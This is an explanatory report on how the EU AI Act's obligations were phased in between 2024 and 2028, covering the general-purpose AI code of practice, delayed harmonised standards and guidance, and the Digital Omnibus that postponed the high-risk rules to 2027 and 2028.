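# The European AI Office's timeline for phasing in the AI Act, 2024 to 2028

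## The original schedule and what the Commission owed at each stage

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but no company had to obey any of its rules on that day. The rules were to start applying in stages over the following three years. For several of these stages, the European Commission, the EU's executive, owed guidance, templates or further legislation that companies and national authorities would need.

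The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk their use poses. It bans some practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or an AI safety component in a lift, may go on sale if their providers (the firms that develop them or market them under their own name) meet requirements for documentation, human oversight and similar matters. Chatbots and generators of synthetic images are subject to transparency rules so that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or its output. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their products. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added this chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal, and it covers large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's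 Gemini. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", have extra duties.

Most of the deadlines bind "the Commission", but the European AI Office does the work. The Commission created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, as part of itself and not as an independent agency. When it set out the Office's structure that May, it gave a unit called Regulation and Compliance the job of coordinating the Act's application. *The AI Act*, an August 2024 inventory of the Commission's tasks by Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, points out that Article 3(47) defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and that every mention of the Office in the Act counts as a mention of the Commission. Zenner called the result legal confusion "at best" and traced it to late drafting. Under the political agreement of December 2023, the Office was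 to handle only GPAI models, but the negotiators then wrote it into many other parts of the text, often in place of the AI Board, where the member states sit. The arrangement is clearer for GPAI models, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce, and obliges it to entrust those tasks to the Office.

### Article 113, date by date

Article 113 of the Act sets the schedule. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text as adopted, expresses the deadlines in months from entry into force. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), a copy of the published law, gives the calendar dates. By default, the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, two years after entry into force, and the article listed the provisions that would apply earlier or later.

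Chapters I and II began to apply on 2 February 2025. Chapter I sets out the Act's scope and definitions and requires firms to make sure their staff understand AI well enough ("AI literacy"). Chapter II has one article, Article 5, which lists the banned practices.

A larger group of provisions began to apply on 2 August 2025. It included Chapter V, on GPAI models, and Chapter VII, on governance, under which member states had to name their national authorities and the EU had to set up advisory and coordinating bodies. It also included Section 4 of Chapter III, on notified bodies, the testing organisations that certify some high-risk systems before sale. The remaining provisions in the group were Article 78, on confidentiality, and Chapter XII, on penalties, with one exception discussed below.

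Nearly everything else was due to apply from 2 August 2026: the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement; the transparency duties of Article 50; the rules on regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out systems under an authority's supervision; and most of the chapter on market surveillance. The original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gave this as the date when enforcement would start at both national and EU level.

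Only Article 6(1) and its related obligations were scheduled to apply as late as 2 August 2027. Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. Annex I covers products including machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since moved the high-risk dates to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

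Article 111 set separate deadlines for products already on the market. Providers of GPAI models released before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems in use before 2 August 2026 fell under the Act only if their design later changed significantly, but those intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Components of certain large EU databases had the last deadline, 31 December 2030.

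The European Commission's *Recital 179* page gives the legislators' reasons for staggering the dates. They put the bans first because they considered the risks unacceptable. The provisions on notified bodies and governance came a year before the general date so that both would be operating when the high-risk rules arrived. For GPAI models, the legislators cited the rapid pace of technological change and adoption. The recital does not explain the extra year for regulated products. Presumably manufacturers needed time to fit the new requirements into the safety procedures they already follow. Another recital encouraged providers of high-risk systems to begin complying voluntarily before the rules applied.

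### Duties first, powers later

A duty under the AI Act can apply well before anyone has the power to enforce it. The clearest case is GPAI models, where the gap results from how the legislators divided the articles among chapters. The providers' duties are in Chapter V, which started to apply in August 2025. The Commission's supervisory powers are in Articles 88 to 94 of Chapter IX. Article 113 brought forward only the confidentiality rule from that chapter, so the powers kept the general date of August 2026. Chapter XII, which covers fines, also started early, but the legislators expressly excluded Article 101, which covers fines for GPAI providers.

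So for a year the Commission lacked several important powers. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model itself and ask for access to it, including its source code. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can back these powers with a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101* page.

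The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, presented the year before its enforcement powers began as one the Act intended, in which providers had to comply from the start and the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them before it could compel anything. Luca Bertuzzi, a reporter for the news service MLex, was more critical. In *EU AI Act’s staggered timeframe might be more fiction than reality* (2025), he called the rules "toothless until August 2026" and questioned the rush to finish a code of practice for them. The two accounts agree on the law but differ on whether a legal duty without a sanction changes what companies do. The order was reversed for models released before August 2025, since the Commission would have its powers a year before those providers had to comply.

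The gap for the bans was formally shorter, at six months. Article 5 applied from 2 February 2025 and the penalties chapter from 2 August 2025. Breaching the bans carries the Act's highest maximum fine, €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. But someone has to investigate before a fine can be imposed, and the Act's procedures for national market surveillance authorities (Articles 74 and 79 to 83), also in Chapter IX, did not apply until August 2026. Bertuzzi was referring to this "misalignment" when he wrote that enforcement of the bans might rest largely on national law until then.

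The legislators knew that the bans would apply before regulators were ready to enforce them. They wrote in recital 179 that the "full effect" of the prohibitions would follow once governance and enforcement were in place, but that the early date would still matter in other procedures, such as civil cases. A person harmed by a banned system could cite the ban in court in the meantime.

### How far each instrument binds

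The Commission's debts took several legal forms, and a late delegated act is a different matter from a late set of guidelines.

Delegated acts are the most far-reaching instrument because they let the Commission amend parts of the AI Act itself. For example, it can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III or adjust the threshold above which a GPAI model counts as posing systemic risk. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either institution can also block an individual act within three months of receiving it, or six if one of them asks for more time.

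An implementing act is just as binding, but it fills in detail without changing the Act's text. The Commission adopts it under the "examination procedure", in which a committee of national representatives votes on the draft.

Harmonised standards are technical documents that the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but if a provider follows a standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. If no suitable standard exists, the Commission can set "common specifications" by implementing act.

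A code of practice is also voluntary, but weaker than a harmonised standard. GPAI providers can use one to show that they meet their duties, and those that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission has described the GPAI code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research noted that only a standard brings the presumption of conformity. Under the Act, the Commission can strengthen a code by approving it through an implementing act, which gives it general validity across the EU. If a code proves inadequate, the Commission can impose common rules instead.

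Guidelines set out how the Commission reads the law. They do not bind courts, but the Act gives them some legal weight. Under Article 80, an authority that suspects a provider of wrongly classing its system as not high-risk must judge the case by both the conditions in the Act and the Commission's guidelines. Under Article 99, member states must also take the guidelines into account when they write their rules on penalties.

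### The dated debts

How much the Commission owed depends on what one counts. The law firm CMS counted more than 80 accompanying measures. Zenner counted 130 responsibilities, 39 of which he called secondary legislation, a label he used broadly enough to include templates and codes. His list gave calendar dates for only four of those 39. These four are the items due in 2025 and early 2026 in the table below, apart from the yearly assessment. The other entries in the table are reviews of the law. Their dates come from EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), which takes them from the EU's legal database.

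| Due date as first enacted | What the Commission owed | Article | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Code of practice for GPAI models | 56(9) | Code of practice, which the Office had to facilitate |
| 2 August 2025 | Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 73(7) | Guidelines |
| Once a year after 1 August 2024 | Assessment of whether to amend the list of bans and Annex III | 112(1) | Findings sent to Parliament and Council |
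| 2 February 2026 | Guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, with practical examples | 6(5) | Guidelines |
| 2 February 2026 | Template for the post-market monitoring plan | 72(3) | Implementing act |
| 2 August 2028 | Reports on Annex III, transparency and governance; on the AI Office's powers and resources; and on energy-efficiency standards for GPAI models | 112(2), (5), (6) | Reports |
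| 2 August 2028 | Evaluation of voluntary codes of conduct | 112(7) | Evaluation |
| 1 November 2028 | Report on the use of delegated powers | 97(2) | Report |
| 2 August 2029 | General review of the Act | 112(3) | Report, with amendments if needed |
| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement | 112(13) | Report, with amendments if needed |

Each of the four early items was due before the rule it was meant to explain. The GPAI code was due three months before the duties in Chapter V applied. The incident guidance was due a full year before firms had to report anything, which is generous, though the reporting rules are demanding. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining two documents were due six months before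 the high-risk rules applied. The classification guidelines would help a firm decide whether its system was high-risk. The monitoring template would shape the provider's plan for tracking a system's performance after sale, which forms part of the technical documentation. Any delay in these documents would leave companies less time to prepare.

Many other items had no date, including some on which companies depended just as heavily:

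- Guidelines under Article 96 on the high-risk requirements, the bans, "substantial modification" of a system, the transparency duties, the overlap with other EU laws, and the definition of an AI system.
- The template for the public summary of the content used to train a GPAI model (Article 53(1)(d)).
- A code of practice on detecting and labelling AI-generated content (Article 50(7)).
- The request to the standards bodies, which Article 40(2) required "without undue delay".
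- Implementing acts on regulatory sandboxes (Article 58) and on plans for testing systems in real-world conditions (Article 60).
- Implementing acts on how the Office evaluates GPAI models (Article 92(6)) and on the procedure for fining their providers (Article 101(6)).
- The public database of high-risk systems (Article 71), a simplified documentation form for small firms (Article 11) and a questionnaire to help deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27).

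For some of these, the practical deadline was the date the underlying duty began. GPAI providers had to publish their training summaries from August 2025, so they needed the template by then. Article 96, which covers the guidelines, however, applies from the general date of August 2026. On a strict reading, the Commission did not have to explain the bans until then, 18 months after they took effect.

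Zenner listed the acts on evaluations and fines as due "when deemed necessary". That seems too lax, because under both articles the Commission "shall adopt" them. It had to adopt them but could choose when. Without them, it would gain its powers over GPAI models in August 2026 with no detailed procedure for testing a model or fining its provider.

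## August 2024 to August 2025: the prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's definitions, AI literacy duty and Article 5 bans were its first rules to apply, starting on 2 February 2025. The Commission published its explanation of the bans two days later, and its explanation of what counts as an AI system two days after that. Neither document had a deadline, so the Commission broke no legal duty by publishing them after the rules began to apply. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models was due on 2 May 2025 and arrived 69 days late.

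### The bans and the definition of an AI system

Article 5 at first contained eight bans. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German network regulator, lists them with examples:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerable people, as with a toy that encourages children to take dangerous risks
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
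- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

Each ban has several conditions and applies only to systems that meet all of them. A ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, followed in December 2026.

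The European Commission published its guidelines on these bans on 4 February 2025, according to its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), but it had approved only the content of a draft and did not formally adopt them until 29 July. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) explains that formal adoption had to wait until all the translations were ready, and that the guidelines would be "applicable" only from then. The Commission also published guidelines on the definition of an AI system on 6 February, according to its *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), and adopted them on 29 July. The delay probably mattered little in practice, since companies could read the English text from February and the guidelines do not bind courts in any case.

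The guidelines set out the Commission's reading of some disputed points about the bans. The Commission applies the ban on social scoring to private companies in any sector, as well as to governments. Article 5's ban on emotion recognition refers to systems that infer a person's emotions, but the Commission limits it to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression. A call centre that uses webcams and voice analysis to detect anger in its staff therefore breaks the ban, but software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of their emails presumably doesn't. Detecting tiredness or illness is also outside the ban, because the Commission treats these as physical states, not emotions.

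The definition guidelines matter for the whole Act because neither the bans nor the high-risk rules apply to software that is not an AI system. The central test in Article 3(1) is whether a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) applies this test to include machine learning and older expert systems that reason from rules and facts encoded by human specialists. The boundary with ordinary statistics was harder to draw. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up and approximate traditional methods "such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission concedes that such systems can infer, but considers that they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this.

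Lenders have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, and credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so this paragraph matters to them. It is not well drafted, because a reader could take it to exclude regression models in general or only those that speed up some other calculation. The age of a technique is also a strange test for a definition based on inference, since a regression model learns its weights from data just as newer models do. The Commission added that no automatic determination is possible and that each system needs its own assessment, so a bank with an old scoring model is not much better informed than before.

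There has been little enforcement so far to test these readings. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, dates enforcement of the bans from August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates it from August 2026. For that report, the Commission asked member states whether the list of bans needed changing. Most saw no need at that stage, and they repeatedly said they had too little practical experience to judge.

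### How the code of practice came about

The Act states the duties of GPAI providers in general terms. For example, a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but the Act does not specify how a web crawler should treat a newspaper's site. The code of practice was meant to fill in such details.

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. It appointed independent experts, 13 by the end, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they wrote the text. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the first round had nearly 1,400 participants, including AI companies, academics, rights-holders and civil society groups. The plan was for each working group to meet three times to discuss successive drafts, with written comments in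 between, and for the Office to present a final version in April 2025.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the second. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that the third draft, due in mid-February, did not appear until 11 March. Comments on it closed on 30 March, which left about a month to write a final text that both the companies and their critics could accept.

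Technology industry bodies objected to the draft code of practice's provisions on copyright and transparency and to external risk assessments, which they considered burdensome. Rights-holders thought the draft was too weak. STM, the association of scholarly publishers, warned in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that it could undermine protections in existing law. Spain was among the governments that wanted a comprehensive revision.

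Civil society organisations and people who had negotiated the Act also complained that the experts had weakened the code from draft to draft. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei (2025) and other negotiators from the Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency urged Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to reject the code if necessary. The Act uses a model's capabilities to decide which providers have extra duties, but those providers must then assess the systemic risks their models actually pose, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused these two legal questions. Stieffatre, in *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’*, wrote that some measures, such as those to prevent violations of human rights and privacy, had become voluntary.

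Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune (2025) that he saw American pressure behind this. He thought it naive to hope that concessions would satisfy the Trump administration, because "it would never be enough". The US Mission to the EU had written to the AI Office about the code. Stieffatre reported that the mission called for the code's withdrawal, whereas STM described a letter that acknowledged improvements and asked for more flexibility and better protection of trade secrets.

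### Why it missed the deadline

In a message to participants quoted in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), the AI Office explained the delay by saying it had prioritised "extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)" and wanted to allow four weeks for a consultation on separate guidelines for GPAI models. *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July* (Newman, 2025), a report on remarks by the Office's head, Lucilla Sioli, also attributes the delay to the Commission trying to secure the support of major AI companies amid pressure from the US government.

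These explanations are compatible. The third draft was already more than three weeks late, so the original timetable was probably too tight for a text with over a thousand contributors. The largest providers also had leverage that they would not have had over a binding act, because a voluntary code is of little use if they refuse to sign it.

Under Article 56(9), the Commission could set common rules for GPAI providers by implementing act if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. Both sides had reason to avoid this. The companies would have faced binding rules instead of a voluntary code, and the Commission would have had to draft those rules and get them past a committee of national representatives while several governments wanted to delay the Act. The Commission never used the power, because the final code arrived on 10 July, about three weeks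 before the duties began.

### What the code contains and who signed it

The final version has 40 measures in three chapters. The transparency chapter comes with a form on which providers can record the information the Act requires about their models. One of the five measures in the copyright chapter commits signatories to using web crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may collect from a website. Rights-holders disliked this because robots.txt was not designed for reserving copyright, but they had not agreed on a single alternative, according to Marcelin and Apraxine.

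These two chapters apply to all GPAI providers. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk, and describes how they can assess and reduce that risk. Reactions were mixed again. Some technology companies complained that the code went beyond the Act. Civil society groups acknowledged improvements on the earlier drafts but were still dissatisfied.

On 17 July, the AI Office invited providers to sign the code of practice. On 1 August, one day before the providers' duties applied, the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate for demonstrating compliance, but the Commission did not approve it by implementing act.

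The Commission announced 26 signatories the same day, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed xAI and 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. It did not list the large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

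### The guidelines, the template and the scientific panel

Companies also needed to know whether they were GPAI providers, which the Commission addressed in guidelines published on 18 July 2025. The main test is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model that passes this threshold but can do only one narrow task, such as playing chess, does not count. The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk, which is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above that threshold belongs in the stricter category, though the provider can argue otherwise.

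The guidelines also treat a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Few companies that fine-tune a large model for their own use come close to the threshold, so most do not become providers under this rule.

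On 24 July, the Commission published the template for the public summary of training data, which the AI Office had prepared separately from the code. Providers use it to describe the main sources of their data, including large public datasets and the web domains from which they scraped the most content. The summary gives rights-holders an idea of whether a provider has used their work, but does not list individual works.

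The Commission had completed another part of the GPAI system in March 2025, when it adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, which set up a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office. The panel's tasks include alerting the Office to models it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level. The Act required this implementing act but set no deadline for it. Alerts are the panel's most important function, but they fall under a part of the Act that applied only from August 2026, well after the panel's legal basis was in place.

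### The calls for a pause

By early July 2025, with the code still missing, many companies wanted the EU to postpone the rules. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a law firm's news report, says that 50 European business leaders asked the EU to postpone the rules on both general-purpose models and high-risk AI for two years and simplify them first. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) reported that Google, Meta, Mistral, the chip equipment maker ASML and several EU governments were among those seeking a delay, partly because the code was missing.

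The Commission refused to delay the legal deadlines. On 4 July, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission was more flexible about the code, and suggested that it might not take effect until the end of 2025. Google and Mistral signed the code within a month of asking for a delay.

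The companies' complaint about time is easiest to judge from the dates:

| Document | Published | Rules it supports applied from | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | 4 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | 2 days after |
| Guidelines on the definition of an AI system | 6 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | 4 days after |
| GPAI code of practice | 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 23 days before |
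| Guidelines for GPAI providers | 18 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 15 days before |
| Template for training data summaries | 24 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 9 days before |
| Adequacy assessment of the code | 1 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 1 day before |

The companies were right that nine days was very little time to complete an unfamiliar template, and that 15 days was very little time to find out whether the Act covered a model. Their case for postponing the duties themselves was weaker. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) replied that companies had known the August date since 2024. It also attributed part of the code's delay to mounting criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration, which makes the delay a weaker reason to postpone the law. The largest providers had also seen three drafts of the code, and nobody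 could fine them for another year. The case for postponement was stronger for smaller developers, who had less opportunity to follow the drafting.

The rules for general-purpose models applied on 2 August 2025, as the Commission had promised, but it did not keep to the planned schedule for the high-risk rules.

### Older and newer models

A provider's deadline for meeting these obligations depended on when it released its model. A company that placed a model on the EU market in June 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, because the model was available before 2 August 2025. For a model released that September, the provider needed the technical documentation, the copyright policy and the public summary of training data at release.

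The Commission could not fine either company under the GPAI rules before August 2026. Since then, it has been able to fine the provider of the September model for breaching them, but the June model is exempt until August 2027. The exemption covers only that model, so if the first company released another in October 2025, it had to comply for the new one immediately.

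## How the high-risk deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules depended on supporting work more than any other part of the AI Act. The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. By then, providers needed technical standards to follow, national authorities to supervise them, and guidelines for deciding whether their systems were high-risk. All of these were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

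### The missing standards

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a recruitment tool must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for a developer to test against. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the tests and procedures. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission's revised request refers to Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

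The two bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. In June the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too.

The Commission told the European Ombudsman that after CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish a reference to it in the Official Journal. Companies can rely on the standard for a presumption of conformity only after that reference is published.

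So far one standard, EN 18286, has completed this process. It describes the quality management system that a provider of AI systems needs, meaning its internal procedures for keeping its products compliant. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its use as a harmonised standard from 14 October, about a year and a half after the original deadline. European Parliament Research reported later that month that the other standards were still in development.

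EN 18286 covers the organisation more than the product. A company that follows it can presume that its quality management complies, but still has no cited standard for judging whether its training data are good enough or its software accurate enough, which are probably the harder questions. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their texts will largely determine what compliance means in practice. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the two organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More transparency may not make the drafting any faster.

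### Late authorities and late guidance

Member states had to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025. Some missed this deadline, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, cites the delays as one reason for the postponement. Its recitals do not give the number of states that were late.

The delay also affected product testing. A state cannot designate notified bodies, which assess high-risk AI, until it has an authority to do so. As a temporary measure, the Omnibus allows bodies that already certify products such as medical devices under other EU laws to assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. This period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for those products apply, so the bodies will need a full designation to continue.

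The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Omnibus, still listed the guidance as "under preparation" on 19 November, 109 days later. The delay has probably done little harm so far, because presumably nobody has to report yet. The reporting duty covers high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define them.

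The guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk mattered more, because a company needs to know whether its product is high-risk before it spends money on compliance. A system used in an area listed in Annex III can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that only converts their CVs into a common format may not be.

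Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and a later target, then published a draft on 19 May, 106 days after the original deadline. The law firm Arthur Cox wrote that the draft covers classification thresholds, the role of human oversight, and complex or interconnected systems. The Commission extended the consultation into July and promised a final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have adopted one by 6 December.

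Under the original deadline, companies would have had 75 days to comply after seeing the draft. The final version would have arrived after the rules began to apply.

### A start date that depended on a decision

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, four months after its spokesperson had ruled out any pause. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Annex III systems would have six months from that decision and Annex I systems 12 months. Even without a decision, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and by 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

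For example, if the Commission had made its decision on 1 December 2026, the rules would have applied from 1 June 2027 for a recruitment tool and from 1 December 2027 for AI in a medical device. The Commission would have had to decide before 2 June 2027 to bring the Annex III date forward.

The idea had some logic because it tied the duty to comply to the means of complying, but it had two weaknesses. First, the Commission would have decided when support was adequate, even though it had to provide part of that support itself. The test was also vague. The measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and guidelines, so the Commission could perhaps have triggered the deadline with guidelines alone. Second, a company selling Annex III systems would have learned its deadline only six months in advance.

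The Parliament and the Council dropped the mechanism and kept only the two latest dates. They did not explain this choice directly in the recitals, but in recital 40 they wrote of the need for "legal certainty" and of avoiding further delays. Fixed dates serve both aims, since companies can plan for them and the Commission cannot move them without a new law. They also ruled out an earlier start, but this was probably a small loss because, with one standard cited by December 2026, the Commission would have struggled to justify deciding that support was ready.

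| Systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III (listed uses, such as recruitment) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I (regulated products, such as medical devices) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

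The gap between the two deadlines shrank from 12 months to eight, although the Parliament and the Council described the new gap as consistent with the original one.

### The race against 2 August 2026

The Omnibus had to be in force before 2 August 2026, when the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. Otherwise the EU would have had to suspend duties that already bound companies.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May. The Committee of the Regions, which advises on EU laws, gave its opinion the same day, presumably too late to influence the negotiations. The Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

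The change took just over eight months from proposal to publication, which is quick for an EU law. But until the summer, careful providers still had to prepare for the original deadline, because the delay was widely expected but not certain.

### What else changed

The Omnibus also reduced the number of systems that the postponed rules will cover by narrowing the definition of a "safety component". A component does not qualify just because it is part of a regulated product. The European Parliament and Council explain that a function that only assists the user, optimises performance or adds convenience is not a safety function. A component still counts if its failure would endanger people or property.

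The Act's high-risk rules largely no longer apply to machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers of industrial robots therefore face the same date as makers of other regulated products.

The lawmakers treated the Commission's own overdue work in several ways:

- **Monitoring template.** The Commission owed a binding template for post-market monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. It now has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, 19 months later. The Commission's proposal had included the guidance but no deadline for it.
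- **Classification guidelines.** The lawmakers left Article 6(5) out of the postponement. Companies received 16 more months to comply with the high-risk rules, but the Commission received no extension for explaining which systems they cover.
- **Approval of codes of practice.** The Commission lost its power to give codes general validity by implementing act. The lawmakers reasoned that the codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval was not strictly necessary.

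The change to the monitoring template lets companies design a plan that suits their organisation. It also gives them less notice, because the guidance is due only three months before the Annex III rules apply, while the original template was due six months before.

### Systems already on sale

The Omnibus also moved the cut-off date in Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly.

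A recruitment tool that ranks job applicants for private employers might go on sale in November 2027, shortly before the Annex III rules apply. Its provider would never have to meet the high-risk requirements for that tool unless it significantly redesigned the tool. The exemption covers the "type and model" and depends on when the first copy went on sale, so the provider could keep selling the tool to new customers, and a copy sold in 2031 would also be exempt.

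The second tool goes on sale in January 2028. Before selling it, the provider has to set up risk management, check its data, write the technical documentation, design for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. The two tools could work the same way and pose the same risk to applicants.

The bans in Article 5 apply to both tools despite the exemption. If the first tool were intended for public authorities, it would still have to comply by 2030, the deadline for such systems. If the provider significantly redesigned that tool in 2029, all the requirements would apply from then on.

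It is less clear how much change is significant. Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes", but recital 39 describes an exemption that lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged". Developers update most software often, and retraining a ranking model on new data could change which applicants it ranks highest. In November 2025, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the related concept of "substantial modification". A broad reading of the term would leave few recruitment tools exempt for long, while a narrow one would give providers a good reason to launch before December 2027 and change little afterwards.

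The postponement therefore has a lasting effect on some products. Under the original schedule, a tool launched in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day on sale, but now it may never have to.

### Was the delay justified?

The Parliament and the Council gave their reasons in recitals 2 and 40. Standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Keeping the August 2026 date would have put the effective application of the rules at risk and, in the legislators' view, raised costs without justification.

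The case for some delay was reasonable, because on 2 August 2026 the EU had not cited any harmonised standards for high-risk AI and the classification guidelines were still a draft. Without a delay, a provider might have built its compliance system on a guess about their final content, then rebuilt it a year later.

The case for delaying every high-risk duty by this long is weaker. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so their absence made the requirements harder to meet but not impossible. The Commission could also have used common specifications instead, which recital 40 lists among the late items. Some duties hardly depend on standards. An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to assess them, but the Omnibus postponed that duty along with the rest.

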